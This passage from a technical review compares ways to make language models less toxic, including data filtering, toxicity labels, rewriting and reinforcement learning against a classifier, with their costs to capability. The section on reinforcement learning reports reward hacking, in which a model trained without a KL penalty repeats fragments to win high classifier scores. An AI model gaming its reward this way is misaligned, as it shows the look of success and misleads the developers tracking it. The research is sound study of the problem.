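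Filtering also raised losses more for some groups of people than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering, the model did worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had a lower loss on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on text about European Americans (3.68), but filtering raised the loss for Hispanic Americans the most. Filtering also widened an existing gap between tweets in African American English, which started with a loss of 5.53, and tweets in White-aligned English, which started at 4.77. Only 0.07% of C4's documents are in African American English, so the model had few examples to learn from even before filtering.

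### Less text or different text

A filtered training set is also a smaller one, which could by itself explain the drop in question answering.

The filtered models probably trained for as long as the unfiltered one. Longpre and colleagues give a single training length of about 185 billion tokens for their 1.5-billion-parameter models (88,064 steps of 4,096 sequences, each 512 tokens long). If that applied to every run, the model with 61% of the data trained on each document about 1.6 times as often as the unfiltered model.

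The cleanest test would compare removing a random 39% of the documents with removing the most toxic 39%. Neither team reports a run with random removal. However, Longpre and colleagues trained some other models after removing similar amounts of different text, which comes close to this test.

Two filters used a quality classifier that measures how much a page resembles Wikipedia, books and selected websites. Removing the lowest-quality pages raised the question-answering average by 1.2%, and removing the highest-quality pages lowered it by 3.1%. Both filters kept 73% of C4, so the 4.3-point difference must come from the content of the text or from noise, though it is large for noise. The toxicity filter that kept 76% of C4 lowered the average by 2.0%, which is closer to the effect of removing the highest-quality pages.

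Experiments that removed whole sources from the Pile show the same thing. Removing code and mathematics took out 19% of the data but lowered performance by only 0.1%, while removing books took out 7% and lowered it by 2.7%. Books and web pages contributed most to question answering and also contained the most text that Perspective scores as toxic, so a toxicity filter tends to remove the writing that helps most.

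The amount of data removed may still matter when filters are strict. The lightest quality filter raised scores by 2.5%, while the strictest, which kept 46% of the data, raised them by only 0.7%. The loss of variety may have cancelled most of the gain from better text. The experiments by Welbl and colleagues suggest that what was removed mattered more than how much. They trained all their models for 300,000 steps and saw no sign of overfitting, which too much repetition usually causes. Their strictest filter raised the loss by 34% on the most toxic pages and 7% on the least toxic. A shortage of text alone should have affected both more evenly.

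### Where people and the classifier disagree

To check whether lower Perspective scores meant less toxic text, Welbl and colleagues collected human ratings of 300 continuations for each method, with at least three raters per text. They included many texts with high scores and reweighted the results. On average, the human ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity.

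But the classifier became less informative as the models improved. The rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.30 for the most strictly filtered model, and 0.17 when the researchers also filtered that model's outputs.

Some of this is to be expected when a classifier is used to detect something rare. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 1,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 80 of those and 18 harmless texts, so 18% of its flags are wrong. If filtering reduces the number of toxic outputs to 5, it flags 4 of those and about 20 harmless texts, so 83% of its flags are wrong. The total number of flags falls from 98 to 24, but it would still be about 20 if none of the outputs were toxic.

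The false alarms also cluster around particular subjects. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's high-scoring outputs, but in 30.2% of those produced after the strictest filtering. If a developer lowered the threshold again in response to the remaining high scores, they would mostly be removing harmless text about gay people.

A comparison of dialects shows how this can mislead an evaluation. When prompted with tweets, the most strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 22% for African American English and 14% for White-aligned English, according to Perspective. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error. Each set had only 100 texts, so the raters could have missed a modest gap, but their ratings don't support the gap in Perspective's scores.

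### Why filtering dangerous knowledge has cost less

Researchers have also used filters to keep knowledge about weapons out of models, with less loss of general capability. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents that a classifier linked to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They refilled the training set from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models saw the same number of examples, which rules out the amount of training data as an explanation for any loss.

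When Chen and colleagues filtered the training data, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous science fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. They found no significant drop on MMLU, code or ordinary prose. Mathematics scores rose at some filtering thresholds and fell at others. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the hazardous science being removed.

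A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate classifier on their synthetic test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. But when they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Real web pages apparently differed too much from the synthetic documents. Accuracy on a labelled test set is therefore weak evidence that a toxicity filter will work in pretraining.

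In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. They first searched the documents for a list of technical terms, and about 92% contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A classifier can then pick out the harmless documents among the rest to keep. This filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped the 8.4% of documents that the list had flagged. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, and those trained on filtered data repeated a little of it to reach that total.

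The filtered models scored at chance on the hardest version of the biothreat test, in which the model doesn't see the answer options together. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall decline on PIQA, HellaSwag, LAMBADA and the non-biology subjects of MMLU. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat text didn't fully restore the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxicity filtering gives different results because it targets a tendency rather than knowledge. They call this idea speculation and offer it mainly to explain why the removal of knowledge lasts and the removal of toxicity doesn't. A precise fact, such as which mutations let a virus spread through the air, appears in few documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily work it out. Being insulting requires no special facts. A model can learn vocabulary, grammar and what people are sensitive about from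 harmless text, and combine them into an insult when one fits the context.

Two findings fit this account. The most strictly filtered model that Welbl and colleagues trained still produced at least one toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts, compared with 17% of harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained in 2025 on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text, and a prompt containing several examples of bad behaviour could still make them behave badly.

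The contrast is less sharp when the prompt contains the missing information. Models filtered for biothreat knowledge answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Users have to supply the fact itself to make up for missing dangerous knowledge, while an example of the tone may be enough to elicit toxic text.

The same distinction could help explain why the two kinds of filter affect capability differently. Text about biological threats belongs to a narrow subject, so a filter can remove it and leave novels, news and forum discussions almost intact, whereas toxic language appears in all of these. But the experiments also differ in how much text they removed. The biothreat filter removed 8.4% of the documents, and when Longpre and colleagues used a toxicity filter of that size, question-answering performance fell by only about 1%. A loss that small could easily go unnoticed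 on the tests that O'Brien and colleagues used. The fairest conclusion is that a narrow filter reduces general capability only a little, while a strict toxicity filter reduces it more, partly because it has to remove so much text.

### What developers report, and how to test a filter

Developers often say they filter pretraining data but rarely describe the filter in detail. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements from several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. None of the companies said precisely what it had removed, how much it had removed, what method it had used, or how it had judged the result.

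Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent example, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company removed sexually explicit and similar "not safe for work" material from the pretraining data and scrubbed sensitive personal information. The report's description of this step gives no threshold and no measurement of the effect on capability. The company did most of its safety work after pretraining, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm in future models.

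Filters designed for other purposes can affect how much toxic text a model generates. Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%, but the inverse quality filter raised it by 10%, so the cause is hard to identify. A quality filter could also remove useful writing because of its subject. Reflection AI guards against this by testing its quality classifiers on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written documents about taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open classifier, did barely better than chance on that set.

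The report is more useful as a guide to measuring what any filter costs. Reflection AI tests changes to its data on a series of small models of increasing size. It first fits a curve to the unfiltered models that relates the loss L to the training computation C:

L = aC^b + c

Here c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and b is negative because more computation lowers the loss. The next step is to train a model on the filtered data and use the curve to find how much computation the unfiltered recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. Dividing that amount by the computation used to train the filtered model gives the compute efficiency.

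With invented values of a = 1, b = −0.1 and c = 2, an unfiltered model trained with 100 units of computation has a loss of 2.631. If the filtered model has a loss of 2.640 for the same computation, its efficiency is 0.87, because the unfiltered recipe would have reached that loss with about 87 units. The difference of only 0.009 in loss is equivalent to wasting 13% of the training computation. Reflection AI treats changes in efficiency of up to 5% as noise.

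Small test runs can understate how much a strict toxicity filter harms a model by leaving it less text to train on. Reflection AI trained its full model on 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text but had only 5.5 trillion unique tokens, so the model saw each one about 1.5 times on average. A filter that removed another 24% would raise that to about 2. A small test model needs so few tokens that it would not have to repeat any, with or without the filter. The company therefore shrinks the available data in proportion to each test run, which keeps repetition about the same as in the full run.

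## Labelling or rewriting toxic text instead of removing it

Instead of removing a toxic document, developers can label it as toxic, rewrite it in milder language, or keep it without training the model to predict the toxic words.

### Toxicity labels in the training text

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) cut their training text into samples of 2,000 tokens, scored each one with Perspective and put a short label in front of some of them. The label is a score in the version called MEDA and a sentence in the one called INST. The table shows both formats, using invented samples that are much shorter than the real ones.

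| Method | Harmless sample | Toxic sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | The council approved the bridge. | Only an idiot would build this bridge. |
| MEDA | toxicity: 0.1 The council approved the bridge. | toxicity: 0.5 Only an idiot would build this bridge. |
| INST | This is a non-toxic post. Post: The council approved the bridge. | This is a toxic post. Post: Only an idiot would build this bridge. |

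INST picks the wording of its label at random from several options. Both methods add the toxic label to 90% of the samples that score 0.5 or more. Among samples that score below 0.1, MEDA adds the harmless label to half and INST to 90%. All other samples stay as they are, so the model also learns from plenty of unlabelled text. MEDA writes 0.5 even on a sample that scores 0.8. Writing the exact score instead reduced toxicity much less.

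When someone uses the trained model, the software puts the harmless label before the prompt. Harmless text always followed that label in training, so adding it makes a harmless continuation more likely.

Prabhumoye and colleagues compared the labels with a filter that swapped the 4.1% of samples scoring 0.5 or more for harmless ones. Each cell below gives the toxicity probability, then the average accuracy on five general tasks: LAMBADA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and ANLI, a test of logical inference.

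| Model and training samples | Unchanged data | Filter | MEDA | INST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357M, 96 million | 36% / 47.5% | 29% / 48.0% | 18% / 48.1% | 15% / 47.9% |
| 357M, 150 million | 35% / 48.2% | 30% / 48.5% | 17% / 48.2% | 14% / 48.7% |
| 1.3B, 96 million | 37% / 52.6% | 30% / 52.9% | 16% / 53.0% | 15% / 53.3% |
| 1.3B, 150 million | 37% / 54.4% | 31% / 54.5% | 16% / 53.9% | 14% / 53.7% |
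| 8.3B, 150 million | 35% / 64.9% | 28% / 64.8% | not tested | 11% / 65.3% |

INST lowered toxicity probability by 61% on average in the four smaller set-ups, compared with 17% for the filter. Accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points. The labels and the toxicity results both relied on Perspective scores, so the true reduction may be smaller.

A more serious problem is that the table's toxicity figures for MEDA and INST come from prompts with the harmless label, while its accuracy figures come from prompts without it. Without the label, INST's toxicity probability was 33% or 34% in the smaller models, which is higher than the filter's. So the results on the five tasks don't show whether the model is as capable when its toxicity is 61% lower.

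The only capability test that used the label was E2E, in which the model turns a list of facts into a short restaurant description. With INST's label, the score rose in three of the four smaller set-ups and fell in one. This result is mildly reassuring, but E2E requires little knowledge or reasoning. Developers who plan to use such labels could learn more by also running MMLU with the label before each question.

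The filter didn't lower accuracy noticeably either, probably because it removed little text and Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced what it removed. A stricter filter, with a threshold of 0.35, lowered the smallest model's toxicity probability to 23% and left its accuracy at 48.0%. When they instead removed 2.5% of the documents entirely, without replacing them, accuracy fell by 1%.

Labelling reduces toxicity more than plain removal does, but there is no good evidence that it preserves more capability. The two methods need similar amounts of compute, since both require a classifier to score the whole training set and the label adds only a few tokens to each prompt. Unlike removal, labelling lets anyone who controls the full prompt request toxic text by using the toxic label.

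### Labels on single sentences

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled smaller pieces of text. Their method, conditional training, puts a special token meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence, depending on whether the sentence's score passes a threshold. When the model generates text, the prompt includes the "good" token, and the software sets the probability of both tokens to zero so that neither appears in the output.

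Conditional training reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten, even when an adversary chose prompts to provoke it. The models did as well as conventionally trained ones on other tasks, but these tasks can't have required much reasoning because the models had only about 100 million parameters.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* also tested whether developers could wait until fine-tuning to add the labels. Models that had conventional pretraining followed by 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens of conditional training remained more toxic than a model trained with labels from the start.

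A later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), discusses a capability penalty that did appear on one measure, which used text generated by GPT-3. The thesis suggests that the penalty arose because this text contained none of the special tokens used in training, and so differed from what the model had been trained on. If so, the penalty comes partly from the format of the test. INST may avoid this problem because it leaves about two thirds of its samples unlabelled.

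### Rewriting with HSPD

Rewriting changes the toxic text itself. The method in *Detoxification for LLM*, called HSPD (Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification), works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small model, here Qwen2.5-0.5B, on hate speech. This "toxic model" shows which words a hateful writer would favour.
2. Ask a larger model, usually Qwen2.5-3B, to rewrite each toxic text in acceptable language.
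3. At each token of the rewrite, compare the two models' probabilities and lower the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most.
4. Produce 18 rewrites of each text, three at each of six sampling temperatures.
5. Keep the rewrite with the best average of two scores, one for harmlessness and one for similarity in meaning to the original.
6. Fine-tune the model that needs less toxicity on the selected rewrites.

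The strength of the intervention in step 3 depends on how much the two models disagree. If δ is the distance between their probability distributions, the strength is

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The method selects up to a fraction α of the vocabulary and, for each selected word, subtracts α times the size of the toxic model's logit from the larger model's logit. For example, when δ is 0.5, α is 0.29. If a slur has a logit of 12 in the larger model and 15 in the toxic one, its new logit is 12 − 0.29 × 15, or about 7.7, which makes it about 76 times less likely relative to a word that wasn't selected. When the two models' predictions are similar, α is close to zero and the rewrite is almost unaffected.

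The table shows toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts about the kinds of groups covered by the rewritten texts, and accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 18% | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 16% | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 16% | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 13% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 20% | 49.4% | 46.4% |
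| LLaMA3.1-8B | 55% | 20% | 47.2% | 44.2% |

Toxicity also fell sharply on prompts about disabilities, which the rewritten texts didn't cover. (The paper's abstract gives GPT2-XL's starting point as 42%, but that is the score of two rival methods. The untreated model scored 54%.)

All six models lost accuracy on MMLU, by 2.5 points on average, so the paper is too generous in calling the effect on downstream performance negligible. Falcon-7B lost 4.2 points, nearly 30% of its lead over random guessing. Nearly all the reported scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,531, the size of MMLU's validation set, so the researchers probably used that set instead of the full test set. With 1,531 questions, the standard error of the difference between a model's scores before and after is about 1.8 points, treating the two scores as independent. Only Falcon-7B's loss is clearly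 larger than noise on its own, but all six models are unlikely to have lost accuracy by chance.

Fluency suffered more. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's output rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and its vocabulary became less varied.

The token suppression in step 3 may not be worth its side effects for larger models. Without it, OPT-6.7B's toxicity probability was 19%, only three points higher than with it, and its MMLU score was 34.2%, about the same as before treatment. Falcon-7B's toxicity probability was 18%, and its MMLU score was 36.3%. Suppression was necessary for GPT2-XL, because prompting alone lowered its toxicity probability only to 48% in a smaller version of the experiment.

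These results are weak evidence on whether rewriting works better than removal. The researchers fine-tuned already trained models on just 640 rewritten texts and did not pretrain any model on a rewritten corpus. They also didn't fine-tune the same models on 640 ordinary harmless texts for comparison, so the benefit may have little to do with preserving the original meaning. They used the open classifier Detoxify both to help choose the rewrites and to score the final models, so the toxicity figures may be too favourable.

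Preserving the meaning isn't always desirable. In one of the paper's examples, rewriting an antisemitic sentence as "the Jews have taken control" removed a slur but kept the conspiracy theory. Another rewrite turned an insult aimed at foreigners into a statement that they don't bother the writer, which made the text harmless by reversing its meaning.

### Rewriting for a whole pretraining run

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on data that included rewritten text. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, where harm included fraud and malware as well as toxicity. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote texts that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harmful content in context. For example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. For texts that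 scored 4 or 5, they generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned these conversations into educational articles.

They measured the share of harmful requests that the models complied with, not the toxicity of the models' text. They did so after fine-tuning the models on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The table adds one kind of data at a time, and its last column gives the average score on nine tests, including MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

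| Pretraining data | Harmful requests met | TriviaQA | MMLU | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 35.2% | 27.4% | 42.8% |
| Only text scoring 0 | 43.8% | 34.6% | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 33.0% | 28.7% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 42.9% |

Removing toxic text made the model more compliant with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model never saw harmful content and so didn't learn how to respond to it. Removal barely changed the average test score, so there was almost no loss for rewriting to recover. All the models scored close to chance on MMLU, so it is uninformative here. TriviaQA should show whether rewriting preserves facts, and the models trained with rewritten text did slightly worse on it than the one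 trained only on the safest text.

Maini and colleagues also labelled harmful text by inserting a special warning token at random positions. When the model generates text, the software considers several continuations at once and, at each step, discards the half most likely to produce the warning token next. This reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8%. Adding the token only during fine-tuning left compliance at about 30%, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when used from the start of training.

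Rewriting takes much more computation than filtering. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on one takes about six. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, compared with 6.1 × 10²¹ to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Rewriting would add about a quarter to the training computation, not counting the computation needed to read the originals. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, it would add less than 1%.

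### When to introduce the rewritten data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, repeated this kind of training but introduced the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout, which amounts to simply removing the toxic text.

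The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started after 20% or 60% of training complied with the fewest harmful requests, and the one trained only on safe text complied with the most. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. With the decoding method that avoids the warning token, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the token meant.

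Starting earlier didn't reduce capability. The average over seven tests was 37.2% for the earliest start, 36.7% and 35.6% for the later starts, and 36.1% for safe text alone. Most of the gap between the earliest start and safe text alone comes from TriviaQA, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. This contradicts the earlier experiment, where rewriting slightly lowered TriviaQA scores. Scores in that experiment were also far higher for models of the same size, so the test format must have differed. Whether rewriting helps a model remember facts is still unclear.

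Starting earlier also increases the amount of rewritten text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more rewritten text did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. They didn't measure toxicity, so a developer who wants to reduce it would have to test the starting point again.

### Filtering single tokens

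A developer can also keep a document but exclude individual tokens from training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to identify medical tokens, then either masked the loss on those tokens or removed them. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model can't read it either.

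When models had the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering. This advantage grew with model size. Among the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the training computation to match the token-removal model's loss on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. Token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly below the unfiltered model on biology, and about the same as it on other subjects.

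The classifier had 224 million parameters, and running it took only a small fraction of the computation used for pretraining. Training classifiers with one label per sentence or document, instead of one per token, made the filters only slightly worse.

The precision of token filtering should be just as useful for toxicity, because a long novel may contain only a few abusive lines and a token filter could keep everything else. But filtering toxic text probably won't cause the same near-total loss of the target ability, because a model can combine ordinary words from harmless text into an insult.

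Models trained with token removal also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than unfiltered models did, but this result is even less likely to transfer to toxicity. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. They argue that this wouldn't work for toxicity, because a model would have seen the words of a toxic text in other contexts.

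Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested loss masking on toxic text. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 1B, whose training data had already been filtered for toxicity, with toxic Reddit discussions mixed in. One version of the model trained normally on all the text. The second used loss masking, so it received the toxic sentences as input but was not trained to predict them. The third trained without those sentences.

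Normal training on the toxic sentences made the model much more toxic. Masking avoided this and made the model better at recognizing toxic comments than normal training did. Leaving the sentences out didn't improve recognition. The original OLMo was the least toxic model but the worst at recognizing toxicity, so masking still involves some trade-off compared with plain removal.

Masking did not noticeably worsen the model's predictions compared with leaving the toxic sentences out. Perplexity on OLMo's usual kind of training text was 10.82 with either method, and on harmless Reddit text it was 17.14 with masking and 17.19 with removal. Wang and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for predicting the most toxic sentences, which raised perplexity on harmless Reddit text to 17.91. The penalty apparently made the model worse at the informal style that toxic and harmless Reddit posts share.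 The researchers did not test knowledge or reasoning, so masking still needs to be tested on a benchmark like MMLU, in a model large enough to score well above chance.

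## Reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier as the reward

Reinforcement learning can make a finished model less toxic without changing its pretraining data. Developers need only a set of prompts and a toxicity classifier, because the model produces its own training text.

### The training loop

Most early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, applied a simple version called Reinforce-Detoxify to the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Each round of training works as follows:

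1. The model continues a batch of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, writing up to 20 tokens for each.
2. A classifier scores each continuation. Harmless text earns a positive reward and toxic text a negative one.
3. The software subtracts a penalty that grows as the continuation becomes more probable under the current model than under the original one.
4. It compares the result with a baseline, the reward for the continuation the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. The difference between the two is the advantage.
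5. The algorithm changes the weights to make continuations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. PPO removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set proportion in one round, here 10%, because a single large step can ruin the model.

The baseline matters because most continuations are harmless. If a sampled continuation gets a reward of 0.6 and the baseline is 0.9, the advantage is −0.3, so the model becomes less likely to write that text even though the reward was positive.

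The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Faal and colleagues raised or lowered β by up to 1% at a time to keep the KL divergence from the original model near 18. Their formula suggests that this figure covers a whole 20-token continuation. If so, a typical continuation was about 66 million times as probable under the new model as under the original, or about 2.5 times as probable per token.

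### The objective and its ideal solution

Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model continues prompt x with text y, π(y|x) the same probability for the new model, and r(x,y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

expected r(x,y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The best possible π has a simple form, which Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) give in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

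The new probability of each continuation is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one.

Suppose a model can continue "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" in only three ways, with these invented rewards and probabilities:

| Continuation | Reward | Original probability | Ideal at β = 0.5 | Ideal at β = 0.02 |
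|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her by the arm" | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| "his coat and left" | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| "the the the the" | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

At β = 0.5, the three multipliers are exp(0.4) = 1.49, exp(1.8) = 6.05 and exp(2) = 7.39. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.895, 2.359 and 0.074, and dividing each by their sum, 3.328, gives the fourth column. The model now usually writes the sensible harmless sentence. At β = 0.02, even the small difference between rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 becomes a factor of 148, and the model mostly writes nonsense. The expected reward rises from 0.48 for the original model to 0.71 at β = 0.5 and 0.98 at β = 0.02, so a developer who watched only the reward would prefer the model that writes nonsense. The problem is visible in the KL divergence, which rises from 0.23 at β = 0.5 to 3.33 at β = 0.02.

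Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This makes β values hard to compare between projects. Hugging Face's guide *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* recommends using the classifier's raw logit as the reward because training converged more smoothly than with a probability. Logits have no fixed range, so a β that is strict for rewards between 0 and 1 may be very loose for logits.

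If every continuation of a prompt gets the same reward, the multipliers cancel and the solution leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model that reached this solution would therefore answer chemistry questions as well as before, provided that the classifier scored right and wrong answers as equally harmless. Any capability loss must come from the classifier's scores or from training that doesn't reach the solution.

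### How training loses capability

Classifier scores vary between harmless texts. Suppose the reward is one minus the toxicity score, and a correct answer about breast cancer has a toxicity score of 0.30 while a vague, wrong one has a score of 0.05. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to the correct one by 1.65 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.05.

A model can also learn to produce text that earns a high reward without being any better, a problem called reward hacking or reward exploitation. When Faal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, their model began some continuations normally and then repeated a fragment such as "cour" or "prec" until it reached the token limit. Their classifier had been trained on human comments, which rarely look like this, and had not been trained to give nonsense a low score. With the penalty, the model continued the same prompts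 in ordinary, if slightly clumsy, sentences.

Training against toxicity can reduce capability even when the classifier is right, because both depend on the same weights. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this in terms of gradients. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Suppose a model had just two weights, with a gradient of (1, −2) for safety and (1, 1) for reasoning. Their inner product is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1. Because this is negative, a training step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. With a step size of 0.1, the reasoning loss rises by about 0.1.

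Before each step, *SAVeR²* removes the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with the reasoning gradient. In this example, the corrected gradient is (1.5, −1.5). Its inner product with the reasoning gradient is zero, so a small step no longer affects reasoning. The step keeps 90% of the original improvement in safety. The correction requires a batch of reasoning problems at every step, and it protects only the abilities that those problems use.

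The KL penalty has a similar limitation. The software computes it only on the training prompts, so it holds the model close to the original only on those prompts. Toxicity prompts tend to be narrow. Hugging Face's guide keeps only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, to give the model more chances to produce toxic text and learn from it, and shortens them to between 10 and 15 tokens. A model could stay close to the original on these fragments and still drift from it on contract law or Python. Adding ordinary text to the training mix, as Meng and colleagues did with Wikipedia, applies the penalty to a wider range of text.

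Some runs fail because the model collapses. Hugging Face found that its largest models collapsed easily if the learning rate was too high. Lin and colleagues ran PPO more than 20 times and found that models with β below 0.05 collapsed before reaching the highest reward. The warning signs were shorter answers, unfinished sentences, sudden refusals and a sharp drop in reward.

### Early results for toxicity and fluency

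Quark, an alternative to PPO, is closer to the labelling methods used in pretraining. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had the model write continuations, sorted them by reward into five equal groups, and put a special token for its group in front of each one. The model then trained to predict all the texts, with a KL penalty at every token. It always started new samples from the best group's token, so the rewards in that group rose from round to round. Users of the finished model put the same token before their prompts. Quark doesn't need to estimate a baseline, which makes it simpler and more stable than PPO.

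In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of PPO, one with a single reward for the whole text and one with a reward after each sentence. Like Lu and colleagues, they used GPT-2 large, took the reward from Perspective and measured the output's perplexity under GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Toxicity measure | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
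|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (Lu and colleagues) | Probability over 25 tries | 52% | 4.4% | 11.3 | 14.3 |
| Quark | Probability over 25 tries | 52% | 3.5% | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| PPO, whole-text reward (Wu and colleagues) | Average maximum of 4 tries | 0.192 | 0.130 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| PPO, sentence reward (Wu and colleagues) | Average maximum of 4 tries | 0.192 | 0.081 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Reinforce-Detoxify lowered the probability of generating toxic text at least once in 20 tries from 23% to 0.5% on harmless prompts and from 70% to 4% on toxic ones. Perplexity stayed within about 10% of the original model's on prompts about people of different genders and ethnic groups, but it rose from 71 to 95 on prompts about religion, an increase that would mostly disappear in an average over all subjects.

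These reductions look enormous, but Perspective was used both to reward the models and to evaluate them in every row of the table. Human ratings of Quark's output suggest that this matters. Lu and colleagues asked people to compare it with text from a GPT-2 model trained further on harmless documents. According to Perspective, that model's toxicity probability was 36%, ten times Quark's. Yet the raters found each model's text less toxic than the other's in 12% of comparisons. Few single continuations are toxic, so this test could easily miss a real difference, but it should probably have detected one as large as Perspective's scores imply.

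It is fairer to compare each method's perplexity with that of its own starting model than to compare the methods directly. *Quark* lists a perplexity of 32.4 for the controlled decoding method of Liu and colleagues, which makes reinforcement learning look far more fluent. But the two sets of figures apparently come from different set-ups, because Liu and colleagues measured 25.5 for unaltered GPT-2, while *Quark* reports 11.3.

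Results were weaker for larger models. Hugging Face tested three models on 400 toxic prompts each. Average toxicity fell from 0.188 to 0.092 for GPT-Neo-2.7B, but only from 0.170 to 0.151 for GPT-J-6B. The standard error of the GPT-J-6B difference is about 0.02, so it could be due to chance.

None of these toxicity experiments included MMLU or a comparable test of knowledge, so the best-known results for this method provide almost no evidence about capability loss. Meng and colleagues measured a 1.5-point drop in Llama-7B, which is more informative.

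### Rewards for single sentences

A single reward at the end of a text doesn't indicate which part was toxic. If the model writes two harmless sentences and one insult, the algorithm makes all three less probable, at least until many other samples have averaged out the mistake. Making harmless sentences less probable may be one reason the model loses fluency.

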